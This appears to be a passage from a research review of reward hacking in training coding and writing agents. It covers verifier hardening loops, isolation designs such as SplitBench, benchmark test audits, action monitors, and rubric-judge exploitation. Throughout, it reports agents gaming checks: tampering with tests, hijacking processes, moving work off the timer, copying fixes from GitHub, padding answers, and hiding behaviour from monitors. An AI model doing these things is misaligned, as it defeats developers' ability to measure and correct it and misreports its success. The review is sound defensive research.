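For KernelBench in October, Zeng and colleagues replaced the common code with shared notes. Each fixer writes down the exploit, the repair, its assumptions and any measured harm to legitimate solutions. The software adds whether the patch passed validation, so other fixers can avoid repeating failed repairs. If a fixer borrows an idea, its own patch must still pass the gates.

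### Results in June 2026

In June, researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fairly weak model, both to attack the verifiers and to repair them. They then tested the repaired verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the verifiers' code. It attacked some with a description of an exploit from public reports and others with no guidance. The attack success rate is the share of these deliberate attempts that earn the reward without accomplishing the task.

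| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unguided attacks | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Legitimate solve rate | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results include the extra repair that loosened the defences. The Terminal Bench results cover 77 tasks and count every pass by an attacker as a successful attack, even though some were honest solutions. When a judge removed the honest solutions, the success rate of unguided attacks fell from 31.5 to 12.7 percent.

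KernelBench was easier mainly because it has a single verifier. Each of its 100 tasks in this experiment requires a different program, but the same code compiles the program, compares its output with the reference and times it. Hackers on all 100 tasks were therefore attacking the same verifier, and every general fix protected all of the tasks. Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests and share only some setup code, so much of the repair has to be done separately for each task.

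The June version also left Terminal Bench's tests running in the agent's container. All eight published exploits for that benchmark hijack tools or processes that the tests depend on, and running the tests in a separate container is designed to prevent this. Some tasks can't be verified even with better tests. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but afterwards the container looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file.

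The legitimate solve rate on Terminal Bench fell from 76 to 65 percent, which is a real drawback. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with the reference calculation. This stopped attackers from faking a successful run, but it also rejected honest solutions that had adjusted the model reasonably. A fresh attempt before each patch is accepted shows that at least one solution still passes, but not that all good solutions do.

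### Results in October 2026

Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model again, GPT-5.6 Luna, to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They tested the results with three stronger models, each making three attempts per task in each condition. These are the percentages for Claude Opus 5, a frontier model that Opus 5.5 has since succeeded:

| | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
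| Unguided attacks | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attacks with the verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Legitimate solve rate | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Isolating the verifier provided most of the protection against attackers who could not see the code. The other two attackers fared no better after the loop, with unguided success rates of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a weaker model can build defences that hold up fairly well against stronger ones, for an estimated $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some judging and review.

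Against an attacker that could read the verifier, separation hardly helped and the loop helped only partly. The rate for Opus 5 fell from 67.0 percent after ten rounds to 63.1 percent after fifteen, when the loop ended, so more rounds would probably have lowered it further. Letting the fixer edit the list of files also helped. When the list was frozen after separation, the final rate was 86.6 percent.

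The sample favours the method somewhat. Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that Luna could solve, because validation depends on fresh solutions. Developers would need another way to validate patches for tasks too difficult for current models, which may be the tasks that matter most for future models. The legitimate solve rate also fell more on 155 tasks from SETA, from 92.5 to 84.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

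### One repair or many

Repeated attacks take time, and a developer might prefer to collect a batch of exploits and fix them all at once. Zeng and colleagues tried this. They gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and had the fixer make a single repair. The figures, again for Claude Opus 5, are percentages:

| Method | Attacks with the verifier's code | Unguided attacks | Legitimate solve rate |
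|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with gates | 83.3 | 24.5 | 93.8 |
| One repair, without gates | 72.5 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Repeated repair, with gates | 63.1 | 12.1 | 91.2 |
| Repeated repair, without gates | 57.5 | 7.5 | 71.2 |

In their main discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare the loop's attack rate of 63.1 percent with the 72.5 percent of the single repair without gates. This comparison makes the single repair look too good on security, because it lowered its attack rate by rejecting many more legitimate solutions. The like-for-like comparison is with 83.3 percent, which puts the loop's attack rate about 20 points lower and its legitimate solve rate 2.6 points lower.

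Some of that gap may come from greater spending. The repeated loop cost about $153 in model fees for the whole set of tasks, while the two single-repair variants together cost about $25. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal computation limits what the comparison can show about repetition itself. The Astropy task suggests that repetition also helps. The single repair added new tests there too, but it kept the borrowed comparison function because no attack in the batch had needed to disable it. Opus 5 beat the singly repaired verifier in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired one in none.

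### Taking the verdict away from the agent's code

Even in a clean container, most verifiers run the agent's code and reach their verdict in the same place, so the code can interfere with the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues identify this as a remaining weakness of Zeng and colleagues' design. Their framework, SplitBench, reaches the verdict outside the container. In one of its tasks, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that a certain expression produces the text "ace". A program in the grading container runs the agent's version on that expression and reports the output. A trusted component outside the container compares that output with the expected answer. Hostile code can take over the container and report that all tests passed, but this fails because the trusted component accepts only the value "ace", and the expected answer never enters the container.

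Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this arrangement, at a median cost of about $10 per task. On tasks where the two could be compared, the new verifiers agreed with the originals on 98.7 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 then attacked every task once, given the grading code but not the expected answers. Of the 168 completed attacks, 42 succeeded. None of these exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, and 33 exploited weak tests in the original tasks. In one such task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker passed by submitting a file that listed every number below ten million.

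The success rates of 25 percent and 63.1 percent are not directly comparable, because the tasks and attacking models were different, and Houlamy and colleagues told their attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the network components. SplitBench cannot grade a task whose result is a running service or a speed measurement, which rules out KernelBench. In most of the converted software-engineering tasks, it still relies on the original test runner's report to check whether older features work, though not to check the feature the agent had to add.

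### Malformed inputs and attacks by hand

A developer can find many of a verifier's errors before training starts, without a capable attacker, by fuzzing it. Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that feeds a program many malformed or misleading inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately flawed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests to other software) and short programs, then tested them on inputs that included self-contradictory answers, requests with duplicate fields, and programs that printed the expected text without computing it. The flawed verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while stricter versions accepted none of them.

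Ray then added the stricter checks one at a time to see which mattered. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false positives from 83 to 23 percent. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the remaining false positives. Knowing which checks help is useful because each extra one may also reject good work.

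The study also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted all ten answers in which the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten. Ray interprets the difference as a trade-off between strictness and breadth, but in this small sample the stricter checker also accepted all 40 correct answers. The ten answers were wrong only if the task requires a marked final answer.

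Klavis AI, the company behind *Multi-step SWE*, hardened its verifiers by hand. They run in a separate container, rebuild the program from the agent's source code, and execute it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward. If the build fails, or fewer tests run than expected, the agent receives no reward. This rule closes the gap that Zheng and colleagues found isolation could not close. During development, the team attacked its own verifiers. After each successful attack, it added a check and tested it against the attack and the reference solutions.

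One of these attacks targeted a task to speed up encryption code. The submission stored its answers to repeated inputs and appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. The verifier now changes the input on every timed run. The automatic loop produced almost the same repair on a KernelBench task after a hacker found the same kind of shortcut. Klavis AI describes its attacks and countermeasures but gives no attack success rates, so its manual work can't be compared with the loop.

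### What a zero rate shows

An attack success rate of zero applies only to the attackers tested, with the knowledge and limited number of tries they had. The zero rates for KernelBench in June come from 133 attacks with published exploits and 49 unguided attacks by each of two models. If 49 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). The published exploits were also fixed in advance, and the attackers got no feedback from the verifier.

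Training gives a policy far more chances than that. If an exploit works in one attempt out of a hundred, the chance that it works at least once in 500 attempts is more than 99 percent, and training then reinforces it. For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues' count of 201 tasks that Claude Opus 5 could hack before hardening but not afterwards is limited evidence that those tasks are secure, because the model made only three unguided attempts at each. A task that can be hacked in half of all attempts would survive three attempts one time in eight.

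The attacker's knowledge can matter even more. In the October experiments, Opus 5 failed in every attack on the hardened KernelBench tasks when it had no guidance or only published exploits. When it could read the verifier's code, it succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts. Developers who rely on secrecy would therefore need to be sure that the code does not leak and that the policy cannot infer the checks from the rewards it receives.

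The strength of the attacker also matters. On one KernelBench task, the software labelled the verifier "robust" after the loop had made five repairs and three further attacks had failed. Opus 5 later got past it by moving the calculation from the GPU to the CPU, where the timer did not count it.

A verifier can also have a false-positive rate of zero because it can't parse its inputs. When Ray gave 80 wrong tool calls to jsonschema, a widely used format checker, it accepted none of them. But it could not parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with the wrong contents. Ray recommends reporting how many inputs a verifier could parse alongside its error rates.

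Training can expose flaws that earlier attacks missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents by reinforcement learning, describes audits of the training environments before launch. The developers still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, as the agents became more capable. Some public environments leaked answers, for instance through old versions of the code that contained the fix the agent was supposed to write.

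## Tests that do not match the task, and checks on how a result was reached

Separation and repeated repair protect a test from tampering, but the test may still check something the instruction never asked for. An agent can then do the task properly and fail, or do half of it and pass. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors, benchmarks that turn past bug reports and feature requests from public software projects into tasks for coding agents. The tests come from the original code change, whose programmers wrote them to confirm that one solution worked, not to recognise every good solution.

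### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, the company's 2025 model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of these tasks. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. If all the others were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, were faulty.

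In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the instruction left open. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the instruction, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality the instruction did not mention. One instruction described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1 percent had other faults.

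Unfair tests also favour models trained on the solution. One task needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

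SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the best pass rate on them rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the instruction leaves open, such as the name `get_annotation`.
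- **Underspecified prompts** omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, such as the two unmentioned bugs in the mathematics library.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instruction asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

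Low coverage produces false positives. The other faults mostly produce false negatives.

### Where agents and engineers disagreed

An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. Access to the project helps because nearby code often clarifies vague instructions. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they looked at the automatic analysis.

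The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). Their labels for the type of fault overlapped in 74 percent of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in the same task. They disagreed most about low coverage, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review.

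The 9.4 percent figure is probably too low. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter did not flag, and the filter relied partly on failed attempts. Failures can reveal a test that is too strict, but a test that is too lenient leaves no failure to investigate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* is an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. It names lenient tests as a leading fault. One task required letting people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another project, the programmers wrote an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the old tests, which an agent can pass only by repeating the mistake. The audit relied heavily on Claude's analysis, so its examples are more convincing than its counts.

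### Wrong verdicts on computer use

Similar faults affect benchmarks for agents that operate a browser or a desktop, where a script usually checks an answer, a web address or the final state of the machine. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that had been scored as failures on five such benchmarks. Two language models from different companies reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' verdicts.

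The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3 percent, were wrongly scored. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was broken. One task was to report the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The rate was 21.7 percent for both WebArena and AssistantBench, but for different reasons. WebArena's checker rejected good answers, while AssistantBench sent agents to live websites that blocked them or no longer worked. WorkArena, which checks records in a business application, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. These differences are uncertain because each benchmark had only 23 to 57 runs. The overall rate is also uncertain, because estimates from the two models and two groups of people ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent on the 104 runs they all judged. When the models worked without screenshots, one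 found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other 6 instead of 10. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so they have no estimate of how often these checkers pass bad work.

### Loosening the test or completing the instruction

A developer who finds an overly strict test can loosen it, add the missing requirement to the instruction, or drop the task.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried loosening tests on a large scale. They asked two language-model judges whether every reasonable solution to a task would pass its tests, and flagged the task if both answered no. The judges caught 89 percent of the tasks whose tests human audits had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4 percent of sound tasks. In total, the judges flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

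Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best published submissions. Of these, 61 percent passed, enough to raise a submission's score by up to 12 percentage points. Some of those passes are probably wrong solutions that the looser tests no longer catch. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed solutions passed. The gap between the two pass rates suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct solutions, but the control shows that loosening can let many solutions through even when the tests needed little fixing.

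Tests on the same benchmark can also be too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20 percent of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. But tightening tests can make them reject correct solutions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 61.9 percent of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak ones were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

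In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) completed the instructions instead. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. In their revision for the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, they never changed a test to fit an instruction. If a test checks a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how to program it. In one task, agents followed the instruction and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", so the team added a sentence to the instruction saying to remove the ending. For repairs like this, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution worked from the new text alone, and the team accepted the repair only if that engineer's solution passed.

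Completing the instruction keeps the test strict and makes it fair, but tells the agent more about the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already criticized the benchmark for listing requirements that went far beyond what the tests needed. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks where a fair instruction would have given the solution away. They also discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, because their engineers did not write new ones.

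In total they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66 percent of the benchmark. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure of 30 percent, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, so very few of them can still reject good solutions from that model. This result makes the revised benchmark look slightly better than it is, because the team used failures by Opus 5, among other models, to find tasks that needed attention.

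### Filtering tasks before training

Developers can drop doubtful tasks more freely in training than in a benchmark, because they can generate new ones automatically. The Qwen team's basic check is that a test script fails on the broken project and passes on the fixed one, but this does not show that the script tests for the problem the instruction describes. *The Verification Horizon* describes an additional judge that inspects each task for such mismatches. The judge has to catch instructions that are only a few words long or refer to a private discussion the agent cannot read, and tests that pass only if the agent reproduces a spelling mistake from the original program.

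The judge is an agent that can read the project's files, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. It examines each task several times and takes the majority verdict. The team compared these verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people had also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge approved.

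| Judge (Qwen-Max, three votes) | Clarity: precision | Clarity: recall | Agreement: precision | Agreement: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 95.50% | 92.21% | 73.47% | 76.60% |
| With worked examples | 100.00% | 85.71% | 78.72% | 78.72% |
| With examples and the reference solution | 100.00% | 83.12% | 75.93% | 87.23% |

Judging whether a task was clear was easier than judging whether its tests matched it. The last version of the filter had the best balance of precision and recall on the second judgment, but roughly one in four of the tasks it approved still had tests that did not match. The filter therefore reduces the number of mismatched tasks but leaves many in the training set.

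A low pass rate can also be a sign of bad tasks. The judge found a much larger share of bad tasks among those a Qwen model never solved than among those the model usually solved. A developer who assumed every unsolved task was hard would spend a lot of computation on tasks that cannot reward good work. When the team trained a model on the filtered tasks, the model's scores rose on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

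### Reviewing the agent's steps

Even a test that matches the task checks only the finished program, so it cannot show whether the agent worked out a fix or copied it from the project's website.

Before training, the Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed its agents' runs under those conditions. Runs in which the agent tampered with tests passed less often than average, so the precautions had removed much of the advantage of tampering. Runs in which the agent retrieved the solution made up only 4.32 percent of the total, but they still passed more often than average, at 72.34 percent compared with 59.99 percent overall.

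The team therefore added a monitor to the training loop. Software logs every command the agent runs, every network access, and every file it opens or edits. The monitor compares this log with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix. Each entry in the list gives the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. If a run matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty reduces its reward, even when the tests pass.

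The team trained one model with the monitor and one without it. A run that passes the tests counts as "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't. The figures are percentages of all runs.

| Benchmark | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 |
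| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 |

Without the monitor, the share of clean passes dropped sharply late in training while the ordinary test score, which counts both clean and hacked passes, stayed high. With the monitor, the test score fell from an average of 68.8 percent to 61.1, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

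The main weakness of the evidence is that the same monitor determined both the penalty and which passes counted as clean. A pass reached by an illegitimate route that the monitor does not recognise counts as clean, and the penalty creates an incentive to use such routes. The fall to 0.56 percent shows that the model largely stopped doing what the monitor detects. To show that the model had stopped taking shortcuts, the team would need a reviewer that played no part in training.

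Some of the rise in clean passes may also reflect models copying solutions less often rather than becoming more skilled. Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it could apparently have solved about two thirds of these tasks without copying.

A broader objection is that penalising what a reviewer sees can teach a model to hide its behaviour instead of changing it. Dan and colleagues say researchers have seen this happen in training. The Qwen team's design partly addresses the problem, because the monitor reads logged actions, not the model's own account of what it did, and a model can't retrieve a solution without taking an action. The team also updates the list of patterns during training. At intervals, a separate agent reviews a fresh sample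 of runs, including runs that passed the tests, and the team adds any new shortcut that recurs. This protection depends on how well the reviewing agent spots new shortcuts, so it makes sense to remove access to solutions wherever the task allows, as the team did, and use the monitor for what remains.

### Which errors do more harm in training

A false positive on a benchmark task raises the score by as much as a false negative would lower it, but in training the two errors can have very different effects because the policy learns from them.

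If a verifier's errors are random, false positives and false negatives differ little in the damage they do. According to Gupta and Joshi's formula, a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b* shrink the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. If a verifier passes 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of right ones, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so learning continues with a weaker signal. Swapping the two rates leaves the gap at 0.6. In a coding experiment that the survey covers, a gap of 0.3 led to a final score of 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite another experiment, on school mathematics, in which random false negatives did more damage than false positives.

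The case against lenient verifiers is stronger when the errors follow a pattern. Ray argues that a false positive gives the policy an incorrect behavior to optimize for. A false negative mostly removes information, and the policy learns nothing from a test that rejects every correct solution. Policies also sometimes adapt to false negatives. In one experiment, a model started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

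Arunkumar and colleagues could compare verifiers directly because their access-control task has an exact score. They built seven kinds of degraded verifier and trained the same small model against each for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
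| Checks that the cited factors suffice, ignores padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the right factors appear, ignores padding | 0.692 |
| Checks only the final decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of factors at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of factors at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of factors at random | 0.641 |
| Confuses related factors | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
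| Language-model judge | 0.865 |

The model padded its explanations under both verifiers that ignored padding. By the end, the one that checked only for the right factors was awarding 0.974 to work whose true score was 0.692. The one that checked only the final decision gave nearly every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The verifier with a missing access rule scored the model far too low, at 0.619 and 0.458 late in the two runs, and yet the model did about as well as with the exact reward. Since training uses only relative scores, a verifier that marks everything down does little harm if it still ranks the attempts correctly. The researchers call the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations its selection error, and they fitted a simple relation to their results:

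damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that taught the model anything

Damage is the true score lost compared with exact training. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average, about 2.3 times the 0.77 for those that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise developers to err on the strict side when they have to choose.

The final scores support that advice less clearly than the ratio does. The lenient verifier, which checked only for the right factors, and the strict one, which misread 15 percent of them and scored too low on average, had similar selection errors in an audit before training (0.132 and 0.143). Yet the strict verifier's models ended slightly worse, at 0.678 and 0.648, against 0.692 for the lenient one. The formula can still count the lenient verifier as more damaging because half of its steps taught the model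 nothing, so the damage came from fewer steps. A second set of runs gave a ratio of 3.2, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 10.5. The experiment also used only small models on one narrow task. It supports a preference for strictness where the policy can learn to exploit leniency, but not a general rule that a strict verifier trains a better model.

Making every test stricter would be wasteful in any case. Weak tests did no measurable harm to Zhang's small models, but he found a way to predict where such tests would reward wrong programs. Before training, he took only 16 solutions per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. The counts closely tracked the number of false positives later rewarded on each task (a rank correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these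 false positives.

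## How a trained model exploits the judge that applies a rubric

Written answers have no tests to tighten, and the judge that grades them can misapply even a sound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much a policy learns to exploit such mistakes.

### One set of rubrics, two training judges

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The training data were open-ended questions in medicine (about 12,500) and science (about 19,800), and each question had its own rubric. The researchers trained the policy twice in each subject, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. The three reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject, and the training judge and all three reference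 judges marked the answers.

Under the weak judge, the training score rose until the end while the reference score levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, but a developer who saw only the training score would have had no reason to stop training.

### New credit that the reference judges reject

To see what training was teaching at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credit. They took the criteria that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted at the previous one, and calculated the share that every reference judge rejected:

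exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the policy's report on electric buses changes, and the training judge now accepts three criteria that it rejected 25 steps earlier: cost over ten years (weight 5), winter range (weight 3) and the depot's power supply (weight 2). All three reference judges accept the cost criterion and reject the winter criterion. Two reject the depot criterion, but it does not count as false credit because the third accepts it. The exploitation rate is therefore 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent. Because one reference judge's acceptance is enough to rule out false credit, the measure tends to understate exploitation.

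| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% medicine, 75.8% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In science, most of the weak judge's new credit was false from the first checkpoint. The strong judge did much better, but the reference judges still rejected about a seventh to a quarter of its new credit.

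The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy gets no better at exploiting the judge. If every checkpoint brings 40 false credits, and the genuine ones fall from 60 to 20 as the easy improvements run out, the rate climbs from 40 to 67 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues report, however, that the number of false credits also increased during training. Larger medical models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave better answers according to the reference judges, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

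An outside test points the same way. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and neither its rubrics nor its grading model, GPT-4.1, played any part in the training. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The weak judge was therefore still of some use by this measure, since the model lost only about a fifth of its gain. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter, but its own scores give 19 percent.)

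### Three kinds of false credit

The four training runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's mistake. The researchers sorted these sentences into three types. The examples below are invented.

| What the judge does | Criterion | What the report contains | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
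| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | Estimates the ten-year cost and lists the assumptions | A cost with no assumptions | 36.0% |
| Treats unstated content as stated | States that the depot needs a larger power supply | A plan to charge 40 buses there overnight | 34.6% |
| Accepts a related topic in place of the precise claim | Identifies the routes a bus could complete in January | A paragraph on how cold affects batteries | 29.4% |

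The most common mistake, at 32.9 percent, was accepting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The judges' prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so such an instruction is evidently not enough to prevent this mistake.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types made up nearly the same proportions for both. The proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general difficulties in applying rubrics rather than the quirks of one model. If so, a better judge should make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and developers could write criteria to guard against them, for instance by splitting a double requirement into two criteria. The study did not test that remedy.

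The similarity has two other possible explanations. Both judges applied the same rubrics, and any judge would make many partial-credit mistakes on a collection full of double requirements. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each mistake, not its subject matter, which could have hidden real differences between the judges.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

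Calculating the exploitation rate requires three frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge. It relies on a policy doing much better when it can read the rubric. Before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the reference judges when its instructions included the rubric, and 0.25 without it. Training should make the model's ordinary answers more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

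The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and collect ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. Suppose the average log-probability is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.6 without it, which gives a gap of −0.6. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −1.2 and doesn't change the other, the gap narrows to −0.2, and the model has learned more of the rubric's criteria. If the gap stops narrowing while the training score continues to rise, the judge is probably rewarding something other than those criteria.

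Within each of the four runs, the gap and the reference score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than the timing of the peaks, since any two curves that rise early and flatten later will correlate well. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. Across the three sizes of medical model trained with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the reference score at most 0.13 percent below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

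The researchers checked two ways a narrowing gap could mislead. The first was that the answers written with the rubric might be getting worse, but the reference judges' scores for those answers held steady. The second was that answers might be getting longer and filling up with predictable phrases. But the gap stopped narrowing under the weak judge, where medical answers grew the most, to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the strong judge.

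The signal compares checkpoints within one run and does not measure absolute quality. Each result comes from a single training run. The target is an answer written to fit the rubric, so the gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself. This is a serious limitation, because Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a rubric can reward worse answers even when it is applied well.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

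An ordinary judge has many weaknesses, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known weaknesses. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each on medical questions and instruction-following tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter policy.

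The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, where the combined reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score fell or levelled off. Self-praise did the most damage in medicine. The model trained with that bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

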